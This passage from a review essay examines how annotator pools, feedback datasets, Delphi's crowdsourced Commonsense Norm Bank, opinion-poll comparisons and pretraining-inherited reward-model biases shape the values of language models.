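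By the same arithmetic, real groups usually differ less than the illustrative groups that choose A 80 percent and 20 percent of the time, where membership would explain 36 percent of the variance. If membership explains 10 percent, two equal groups would choose A about 66 percent and 34 percent of the time on a question that divides the whole population evenly. Changing which raters are recruited can therefore change the majority answer on a close question, but will seldom do so when one answer has a clear lead.

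Some groups of raters barely differ on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit it. Ten people judged each request, drawn from a pool of 550 who mostly lived in the US and the UK. Raters from England, from the US and from elsewhere each chose the empathetic action 42 percent of the time. Women chose it 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent, while the youngest adults chose it 47 percent of the time and the older groups 41 or 42 percent.

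These rates are averages over hundreds of situations, which can hide disagreement in two ways. First, members of the same group may disagree with one another. The ten raters split almost evenly on many requests and were nearly unanimous on others. Ali and colleagues also found disagreement within groups. On a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, raters within each of their groups reached only 0.33 to 0.44 on toxicity.

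Second, differences between groups can point in opposite directions and cancel out. For example, 80 percent of younger raters might choose empathy in disputes with parents and 20 percent in disputes with colleagues, while older raters do the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of dispute, each group's rate would be 50 percent, and the averages would show no generation gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues report stable rates for each trait, which rules out a general tendency for one nationality or sex in their pool to be much more empathetic than another, but the groups could still disagree over what a particular person should do.

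Language models did not reproduce this division. When people split evenly on a request, repeated answers from one model recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time. Training a model strongly towards high reward scores could produce this uniformity, but Taubenfeld and colleagues did not test its cause. They also don't argue that an assistant should copy the population's split, since users may want consistent advice.

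### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

All these comparisons assume that a rating expresses something the rater values. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this before they work out how to combine ratings. The argument is based on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that when people were asked the same policy question at different times, many gave answers that varied almost at random. He called these responses non-attitudes. These people had no opinion but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

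Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a change of wording can change their answer. Raters may also understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree about which answer is more helpful without disagreeing about what is good.

PRISM allowed a test, because some participants had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found about 680 such pairs, and in a fifth of them the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then looked closely at 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart:

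- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One participant said "Hello", got a standard greeting in return, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. Someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps finding it balanced at first and evasive later.
- They put four down to mistakes in doing the task, and saw one as a real but unsettled opinion.

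The team picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57 percent figure for non-attitudes can't be extended to all of PRISM's ratings. In four fifths of the similar pairs, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case, and some of the inconsistency may simply reflect which answers appeared together. Participants often rated an answer beside up to three others, so the same plain greeting might get a low rating next to a charming one and a high rating next to a broken one. Ratings of greetings also hardly matter for a model's values.

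A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives stronger evidence on moral judgments. In it, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. When a request was reworded without changing its meaning, 71 percent of ratings stayed within 15 points, and 17 percent moved by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The raters had passed attention checks.

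Dropping inconsistent raters to make the data more reliable would also change its moral content. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 19 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. A developer that filtered for reliability would therefore get a stricter model without visibly excluding any group, much as testing raters against researchers' own answers can remove one side of a dispute. No one has tested whether the filtered data would make a better reward model.

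Calling a constructed preference a weak signal may also be too harsh. A man who has never considered whether he should share the care of his father has to work out an answer when asked, but he may draw on firm convictions about fairness to do it. Many moral judgments probably start this way. A developer can reasonably ask that his answer stay the same when the question is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5 percent of the items as a check that adds little work.

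Repetition cannot detect raters who consistently use a word in their own sense. Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definition of emotional awareness, but if Black and white participants still understood the term differently, part of the gap between their ratings would reflect that difference rather than different judgments of the answers. Letting people decline to choose would help with non-attitudes. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in most comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. Forcing them to pick a side would have added thousands of preferences to the data that they did not report having.

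### What Reddit users, LMArena voters and paid annotators reward

Where developers collect judgments may matter as much as the raters' demographic group. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared several widely used datasets. One draws on Reddit, and another on LMArena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' judgments from Anthropic's early research. They also included PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, whose annotators, like some of PRISM's, were instructed to talk about something that reflected their values.

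For each dataset, the team converted pairs of answers into lists of numbers and used a small neural network to find the ways in which the two answers most often differed. A language model described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". The team then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant and leaving out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics:

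| Raters | Features that raised the chance of winning | Features that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | Anecdotes and encouragement in place of guidance (+10 points), slang (+7) | |
| LMArena voters | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (-31), avoiding sexual content (-14) |
| HH-RLHF annotators | Direct advice without clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (-14), expressing uncertainty or deflecting (-14) |
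| PRISM participants | Solid information on abortion (+11), a neutral and formal tone (+9) | Declining to give personal opinions on controversies (-14), asserting firm opinions (-8) |
| Community Alignment annotators | Practical steps over advice on mindset (+17), optimism (+12) | Emphasis on sustainability (-34) |

Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters penalised refusals more than anything else. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, which the HH-RLHF and PRISM annotators disliked. Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model, so they may reward and penalise the same behaviour.

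The table does not isolate the effect of the people, because the questions and the available answers also differed. LMArena's visitors choose to come, and many probably want to see what a model will do, whereas Anthropic's annotators were paid for a task. The 34-point penalty for sustainability need not mean that annotators oppose protecting the environment. Someone who asks for holiday ideas and gets four lists may find the green one less useful. The features are also only correlated with the choices, and together they achieve about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting them.

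A dataset can record a preference on a point only if the answers differ on it. The 21 models in PRISM often differed in tone or in whether they would discuss a subject, so participants' choices reveal a good deal about refusals. But models tend to resemble one another in substance. According to Ali and colleagues, the study behind Community Alignment compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Meta's researchers therefore told a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and annotators chose among them.

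Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can only choose among the answers it is shown. If all four answers tell a daughter to "look after herself first", an annotator who believes that children owe their parents care has no way to record that belief. She will pick the kindest or clearest version, and training will treat her choice as support for advice she rejects.

Developers can also overrule raters after collecting their judgments. Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals, and trained a model on the corrected data. It did 37 percent better on a safety test, with no loss in general performance. Few people would object to this correction, but it replaced a strong and widely shared preference among the voters with the researchers' own judgment. The team also used the Community Alignment data to learn how much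 weight individual annotators gave to particular features. This improved predictions of their later choices after only a few examples each. A developer could use this method to give one user paragraphs and another bullet points while keeping political or moral features the same for everyone, but it would still have to decide which features to personalise.

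## Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments

Ratings of a chatbot's answers capture a moral view only when the answers differ on a moral point. A team based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried a more direct method. It gathered short judgments of everyday behaviour, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", and trained a model called Delphi to predict the judgment for any situation a user typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the original system. The team's later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), adds new tests and makes more modest claims. Because the team named every dataset, outsiders can trace Delphi's judgments to their sources far more easily than they can trace ChatGPT's or Claude's.

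### The Commonsense Norm Bank and its sources

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.67 million examples from five existing datasets. Four of them supply judgments of single actions or statements:

| Dataset | Source of the situations | Source of the judgments | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Two Reddit forums, an advice column, short stories | Rules written by crowdworkers | 1,449,134 |
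| Moral Stories | Crowdworkers' stories, each built on a Social Chemistry rule | Whether the character follows the rule | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Posts on social media | Crowdworkers' labels for offensive or lewd posts | 28,242 |
| ETHICS (short scenarios only) | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | 20,948 |

The fifth, *Scruples* (2020), adds 28,296 comparisons between two actions, a kind of question the team did not mean Delphi to answer for users.

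*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) directly supplies 87 percent of the examples in the Norm Bank. Moral Stories is based on rules from *Social Chemistry 101*, so about 95 percent of the Norm Bank depends on it. *Social Chemistry 101* draws its situations from r/AmItheAsshole, where Reddit users ask whether they behaved badly; r/Confessions, where they admit to things; Dear Abby, an American advice column; and ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life.

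The judgments came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, not from the Reddit users who replied to these posts. The workers read each situation and wrote "rules of thumb", each of which joins a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). The people who posted on Reddit or wrote to Dear Abby helped determine which subjects the workers judged.

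The 2025 article describes these workers as primarily educated, white and living in the United States. Several members of the Delphi team had helped to build Social Chemistry, but the team had no direct access to the original annotators and could only repeat what each dataset's paper had reported about them. The public version of Social Chemistry leaves out its annotators' demographic details.

The size of the Norm Bank is also a little misleading. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules, and the team's software rewrote them as 1.45 million examples, about five for each rule. Rephrasing helps a model cope with different wordings, but it doesn't add more people's opinions.

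### From a post to an answer

One situation in the Norm Bank is "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans". Jiang and colleagues don't give its source, though it sounds like the title of a Reddit post. A crowdworker wrote the rule that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The team used software to separate the action from the judgment and phrase the action in four ways, as a statement and as a question, each with and without the original situation. Delphi learned to answer "It's okay" to all four.

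The writer was angry about a change of plans, but the worker's rule is about people who change plans, which is a slightly different question. Workers wrote nearly three rules per situation on average, so another rule may have addressed the anger. But Delphi never received details about who had changed the plans or how often, which might have altered a reader's opinion of both sides.

Delphi is a version of T5, a language model trained on C4, so the web filters that removed so much African American English also shaped the language it learned from. Researchers trained T5 on common-sense questions, and the Delphi team then trained it on the Norm Bank. The resulting model could classify situations that no worker had judged. It classified ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but ignoring one from parents who abandoned you as okay.

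### How disagreement dropped out

Most of the Norm Bank has no record of whether people disagreed. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules. If every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters have only one, so nobody knows whether a second worker would have agreed. ETHICS excludes divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, by design.

The team also used rules written by individual workers to train Delphi to predict whether "general society" agrees with a statement. Software reversed each Social Chemistry rule, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and Delphi learned to accept the original and reject the reversal. For many of these rules, the only person known to agree is the worker who wrote the rule.

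Delphi could also label an action "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the individual. This is different from recording that people disagree about the action, because they may disagree about whether it should be up to the individual, as they often do with abortion.

Where workers had judged similar actions differently, training made Delphi favour the more common judgment, and its answer didn't show that others disagreed. A dataset can preserve this disagreement, as Scruples does. It contains 626,714 verdicts from Reddit users on 32,766 real anecdotes, about 19 per anecdote, and uses them to estimate how likely a member of the community is to hold each opinion. A model trained on such estimates could report, for example, that 60 percent of the community would blame the person who posted an anecdote.

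### What 92.8 percent accuracy means

The team's headline result is that Delphi was right 92.8 percent of the time on examples it had not seen in training. This is the average of the last two rows below, which compare Delphi with GPT-3 after the older model had seen 30 sample answers:

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 samples | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort actions into good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
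| Sort actions into bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Accept or reject a moral statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Crowdworkers find its answer about an action plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | |
| Crowdworkers find its answer about a statement plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | |

For the last two rows, three Mechanical Turk workers judged each answer by majority vote. Calling an answer plausible is a lower standard than agreeing with it, since someone might find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible replies to a question about leaving a party early. On the stricter task of choosing among three labels, Delphi was wrong about one time in five. The automatic reversals also partly explain the 98 percent for moral statements, since few people would ever claim that protecting someone's feelings is rude.

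According to the 2025 article, GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without seeing any examples of the workers' judgments. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that models need explicit moral teaching even after their developers have aligned them with human values. But Delphi was trained on well over a million of these judgments, so part of the gap may come from Delphi having learned this group's habits and vocabulary. A thoughtful person from Lagos might also score below Delphi for the same reason.

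The article reports that training on 0.1 percent of the data, about 1,400 examples, was enough to reach 86.9 percent accuracy. The model had probably learned much of what it needed for the test in earlier training, and used the examples mainly to learn the format and the more common judgments. Whether or not that is so, a very small group could have written enough examples to produce most of Delphi's measured accuracy.

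### Failures found by the public

The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public eventually sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and its verdict turned negative only at $15 billion. Within days the website added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting its terms before asking a question.

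Other answers were merely odd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi considered "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team admitting that Delphi struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse.

Failures like these reveal little about the workers' values. Hardly any Mechanical Turk workers favour genocide, and few people on Reddit ask about presents worth $15 million. Delphi probably gave such answers because it had learned to respond to phrases like "for the greater good" without weighing them against the rest of the sentence.

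Delphi's mistakes about customs are better evidence of whose judgments it had learned. It labeled eating with your left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, though many people there find this unclean and offensive. The software had processed the sentence correctly but applied a rule from somewhere else.

### Tests for bias against particular groups

To measure prejudice, the team turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 38 statements and applied each to 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". It counted any failure to affirm a right as bias. Delphi failed in 1.3 percent of the 8,094 cases. The rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class (6.1 percent), particularly poor and homeless people. Groups defined by continent of origin had the next highest rate (3.0 percent). The rate was 0.6 percent for race and ethnicity and zero for gender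 and sexual orientation.

When the team changed the wording to say that poor people "should have" the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent. Delphi may therefore have read some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, where poor people often cannot exercise rights they have on paper.

A score of zero for gender is also less reassuring than it looks, because visitors had already gotten sexist verdicts from the same system. The test covers declared rights, so it misses most prejudice in everyday moral judgment, which concerns who gets blamed. Few people today would openly deny that women have a right to equal pay, but many still judge a mother more harshly than a father for working late.

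To reduce the bias, the team took 78,131 of the public's queries, most of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each and corrected it if they thought it wrong. Training on the corrections produced Delphi+, which roughly halved the failure rate to 0.7 percent. As with InstructGPT, the people who typed in questions helped decide what the model would learn about, and many of Delphi's users had been trying to get embarrassing answers from it.

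### A description of opinion or a moral verdict

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project. They call training a morality model on crowdsourced data, with no ethical framework, "deeply flawed, rooted in a category error". Crowdsourced data can show what a group of workers thinks about changing plans, but no number of their opinions can establish whether changing plans is wrong. Delphi combined such opinions into outputs like "It's wrong", phrased as verdicts, with no mention of who had been asked.

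Jiang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They say that Delphi only predicts people's judgments, and that drawing conclusions about how anyone ought to behave would take further argument. Their reason for starting from examples is that humanity has not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed in a set of principles would be imposing their own. They modeled their approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases.

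The 2025 article answers Talat and colleagues more directly, though briefly. It acknowledges that people disagree about morality, but cites research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between societies. It concludes that it may be possible to teach machines some widely shared morals. This is a good answer to the objection that moral opinion is too varied to learn, but it does not address the charge of a category error, because even universally shared moral views are still opinions.

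The defence that the work only describes moral judgments is stronger for the dataset than for the team's uses of Delphi. In one experiment, a language model wrote stories one sentence at a time, proposing five versions of each sentence. Delphi scored each version's moral acceptability, and the software kept one with a top score. Three members of the team, with two other researchers, have also used Delphi to steer characters in text-based games away from harmful acts. In both cases, a prediction of what American crowdworkers would approve of determines what another system does, so it functions as a standard.

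The team now describes the Norm Bank in terms closer to its critics' view. In 2021 it presented the Norm Bank as representative of "people's morality and ethics". The 2025 article says it represents the judgments of "particular participants", and adds that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. Both versions call the Norm Bank a moral textbook, although it is a record of opinion.

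### A representative crowd or an expert one

Drawing workers at random from the whole American population would have made Delphi's description of American moral views more accurate, and might have removed some of the bias against poor people. But Delphi's answers still wouldn't show how divided people were. If 55 percent of Americans thought a daughter did wrong by keeping her job and paying someone else to look after her father, and 45 percent disagreed, Delphi would output "It's wrong" and be scored as correct. It would give the same answer if the split were 95 to 5. Reporting the percentage would fix this, but Delphi would then be an opinion poll, and nobody would mistake it for a moral adviser.

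If the judges were sampled from the whole world, everyone else could outvote Indians on table manners in India, because Indians make up less than a fifth of the world's people. The developer would have to record where each judge lives and decide whose customs apply to which question, since sampling alone can't settle that.

Majorities can also be prejudiced. Rawls recognised this in 1971, when he argued that moral theory must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to reject some common beliefs. Nobody had asked the crowdworkers to govern a machine, either. In Coyne's terms, their judgments were evidence of what people think but had no authority.

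If the judges had been moral experts, assuming such people exist, their agreement would be some evidence that an action really is wrong, so the verdict "It's wrong" would have better support. But the Norm Bank would no longer describe public opinion, and the team would lose its main argument for starting from examples. Choosing the experts would mean deciding whose moral judgment is good, which is the kind of decision the researchers wanted to avoid.

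Using perfect experts instead of crowdworkers would not have prevented Delphi's worst answers. The experts would have judged only the cases put to them, and the model would still have had to guess about others, such as presents worth $15 million. An expert might also have refused to judge a change of plans from a single line without asking what had happened, but the format gave workers little opportunity to do that.

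The team's later system, Delphi-Hybrid, shows how hard it is to keep researchers' values out. It combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and looks for the judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on difficult questions from the public and fell by 2 on the Norm Bank. The team says its choice of Gert is not an endorsement and that other principles would work too. But whoever deploys such a system still has to choose the principles, without any say from the crowdworkers.

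### Later uses of the judgments and Reddit dilemmas

Researchers can still request the Norm Bank through a form, and Jiang and colleagues offer the trained models on request. The component datasets have stayed in use longer than Delphi itself, partly as tests for newer language models. ETHICS, one of these datasets, includes longer Reddit scenarios that the team left out of Delphi's training data. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), on social reasoning in language models, cites both Social Chemistry and Delphi.

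*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a part of Social Chemistry that does record disagreement. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers judged each of its 400 rules, 100 from each of the four sources. These judgments can show whose opinions a language model matches, not only whether it matches the majority's. The dataset's creators supplied the workers' gender, age and income, which were not public.

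Reusing the data this way allows more careful treatment of disagreement, but it does not make the judges more varied. The 50 opinions on each rule come from the original 2020 dataset, and those three facts about the workers do not include their country or religion. The Reddit verdicts in Scruples are older, from November 2018 to April 2019. Testing a model on them in 2026 compares it with people who chose to judge strangers on an English-language forum before the pandemic. Attitudes to working from home or visiting elderly parents may well have changed since then.

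The 2025 article calls for judgments from a broader, ideally worldwide population. PRISM included people from dozens of countries, but they rated chatbots' answers rather than writing moral rules. A Norm Bank with that range of contributors would need new annotators, because reweighting the existing judgments cannot represent people who never gave any.

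## Experiments on whether text or feedback sets a model's values

Outsiders can trace Delphi's moral judgments to named datasets, but a commercial assistant's values might come from its pretraining text, its example answers or its preference data. Tests of the finished model alone can't separate these sources. Some researchers therefore test a model before and after a stage of training, while others train several models that differ in only one respect, such as the model they start from.

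### Model answers and US opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison of language models' opinions with those of the US public, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer option ("A", "B" and so on) as its next token. They compared these probabilities with the percentage of Pew's respondents who chose each option, in the US as a whole and in 60 demographic groups.

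For the comparison they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. It numbers the options in order and measures the least movement that turns one set of percentages into the other. Moving 10 percent of the answers by one option adds 0.1, and moving them by two adds 0.2. The distance then becomes a score between 0 and 1, which the team averaged over all questions:

alignment = 1 - distance/(number of options - 1)

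Suppose that 40 percent of people answer "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 20 percent "not too much" and 10 percent "not at all". Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 25 percent for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

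The measure rightly treats "not at all" as the largest error. But the model in the last row, which favors no answer, scores better than one that always gives the most popular answer. A model's alignment score can therefore fall simply because its answers become more decisive.

None of the nine models matched the American public as well as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. The models trained on human feedback generally did worse than the base models. These are the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF:

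| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained on feedback was further from every group, including liberals. Much of this overall shift probably occurred because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to one option. But its score fell twice as far for very conservative people as for liberals, and further for poor people than for rich people. The concentration of probability alone doesn't obviously explain these differences.

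Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later models best matched groups that resemble the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. They don't claim that the annotators caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same pattern as the base models, so feedback does not always move a model towards educated liberals.

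### Newer models and other countries

All these models are now obsolete, and the polls covered only the United States. Later studies mostly use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as family, religion and trust. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several, including a 2023 test in which Anthropic's researchers combined 353 questions from this survey with 2,203 from Pew. The models' answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of five GPT models found values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever country the prompt mentioned.

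Newer models also match some countries far better than others, though Western countries do not always score highest. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) reports alignment scores for five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by people's country of birth. The scores ranged from 83 to 95 percent for Portugal and from 73 to 98 percent for Indonesia, but from 6 to 28 percent for Brazil and from 0 to 44 percent for Kenya. The low figures may rest on very few cases, since one and five matches out of 18 would give exactly Brazil's lowest and highest scores.

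Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed a model through its training. The study gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and asked them to answer as each person would. It then divided the spread (standard deviation) of the models' answers by the spread of the people's. A ratio of 1 means that the answers varied as much as the people's did. One set of results covers Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, and the successive versions of Tulu 3 that other developers trained from it:

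| Version | Spread compared with people's | Answers that matched the respondent's |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After direct preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Training the model on example answers removed half the spread, and the later stages did not restore it. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4 had similar ratios, 0.65 and 0.60. So an assistant that speaks for many different people makes them sound too much alike.

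The base model did not necessarily understand people better. Always picking the most common answer to each question would give the right answer 52.6 percent of the time, more often than any version in the table did, so some of the base model's variety may be noise. The test also used only six questions, and the base model received its instructions in a different format because it had not been trained to chat.

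### The objection to multiple choice

A survey answer reveals little about a model's values if rewording the question would change the answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, summarizes earlier findings that models sometimes refuse survey questions or give invalid answers, and that their replies can vary with the prompt's formatting. The order of the options also matters, because a model that tends to pick the first one will look strict or lenient depending on which end of the scale comes first. Researchers still disagree about how stable models' preferences are, and one 2025 critique is titled *Randomness, Not Representation*.

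Santurkar's team anticipated part of this and repeated their analysis with other prompts and with the options in a different order. They found the same overall pattern, but left open whether a model that picks liberal options in a poll would also give liberal advice in conversation.

Other studies word each statement in many ways. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took 239 political statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They combined six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning, with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, or 2,160 per statement, and used them to calculate a score between -1 and 1 for each political issue. A score near -1 or 1 meant the model consistently took one side, and a score near 0 meant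 its answers varied between agreeing and disagreeing.

Averaging can also reveal a weak leaning in a model that answers erratically. This may be why Ceron's team found political stances in most base models, while an earlier study cited in *Cultural Misalignment* found base models comparatively neutral.

### "Freedom" and "love" in reward models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the reward models that developers use to train language models, rather than the finished language models that surveys measure. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on preference data until it gives scores instead of text. The reward model may therefore keep some of the preferences it had before it was trained on any human judgments.

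The team asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This way, the results did not depend on the few answers a model happens to produce. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had applied this method to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's open model Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom".

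To see whether this held more widely, Christian's team tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The team ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two kinds of concern:

- Agency concerns a person's own goals. Examples are "success", "skills" and "capability".
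- Communion concerns relationships with others. Examples are "love", "friends" and "relationships".

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that ranked a kind of word higher would beat a random rank from the other family about 61 percent of the time.

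The Llama models favoured agency only in comparison with Gemma. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words (3.7 versus 2.3 on average), while Gemma's included five communion words and no agency words.

The two families also differed on other moral vocabulary. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results were less consistent. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care words clearly reversed, with Llama models ranking them higher.

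### The implicit reward formula

The difference could have come from later training, so Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, a small Llama and a small Gemma, gave to the same kinds of words. They found the same difference in both the chat versions and the base models.

They then turned the difference between two language models into a reward score. In RLHF, the reward gap between two answers ideally determines how far training shifts the odds between them, and the calculation also works backwards. If P1 is the probability of an answer under the first model and P2 is its probability under the second, then

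implicit reward = c + k × log(P2/P1)

Here k is a positive scale factor, and c is the same for every answer to a given question, so neither affects how the answers rank. The result is the reward that would turn the first model into the second, even though nobody trained either model from the other.

The formula alone gives too much weight to answers that neither model would produce. If a nonsense token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 20 to 60 percent, the logarithm is only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the nonsense token's score almost zero and gives "Freedom" 0.44. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score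 ranked those ten words highest.

When the first model was a small Gemma chat model and the second a small Llama chat model, "Freedom" scored highest of the more than 85,000 tokens they share. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

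### How much preference data narrows the gap

As a controlled test, the team then trained their own reward models from the same small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical settings and preference data. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed about the same. Over training, Gemma's reward model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and Llama's came to score communion words such as "families" higher, but the two did not converge.

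The amount of preference data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons suggest that a developer needs about 100,000 to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. A large company could collect that many. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT yielded at least 198,000 pairs (six or more per prompt), though pairs from the same prompt overlap.

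Larger datasets do not always close such gaps. Reward models that the team based on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed an even stronger preference for communion, and their gap with Llama remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. Another research group's reward models still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

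Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant twice, through the assistant's starting probabilities and through the reward model that trains it. In the earlier example, the judgments of the 70/30 pool of annotators produce a reward gap of 0.49 in favour of answer A. With β = 5 and equal starting odds, the trained assistant gives answer A 92 percent of the time. If the reward model had inherited a leaning towards B that reduced the gap to 0.19, that figure would fall to 72 percent. The size of this leaning is invented, because nobody has measured one for moral advice.

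Most of the study's evidence concerns single-word answers, and a reward model that scores the word "family" highly need not prefer advice that a daughter should leave her job for her father. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which are still very short. The main experiments also cover only two model families, and the team trained only a small set of added parameters. Training all the parameters might remove more of the inherited preference.

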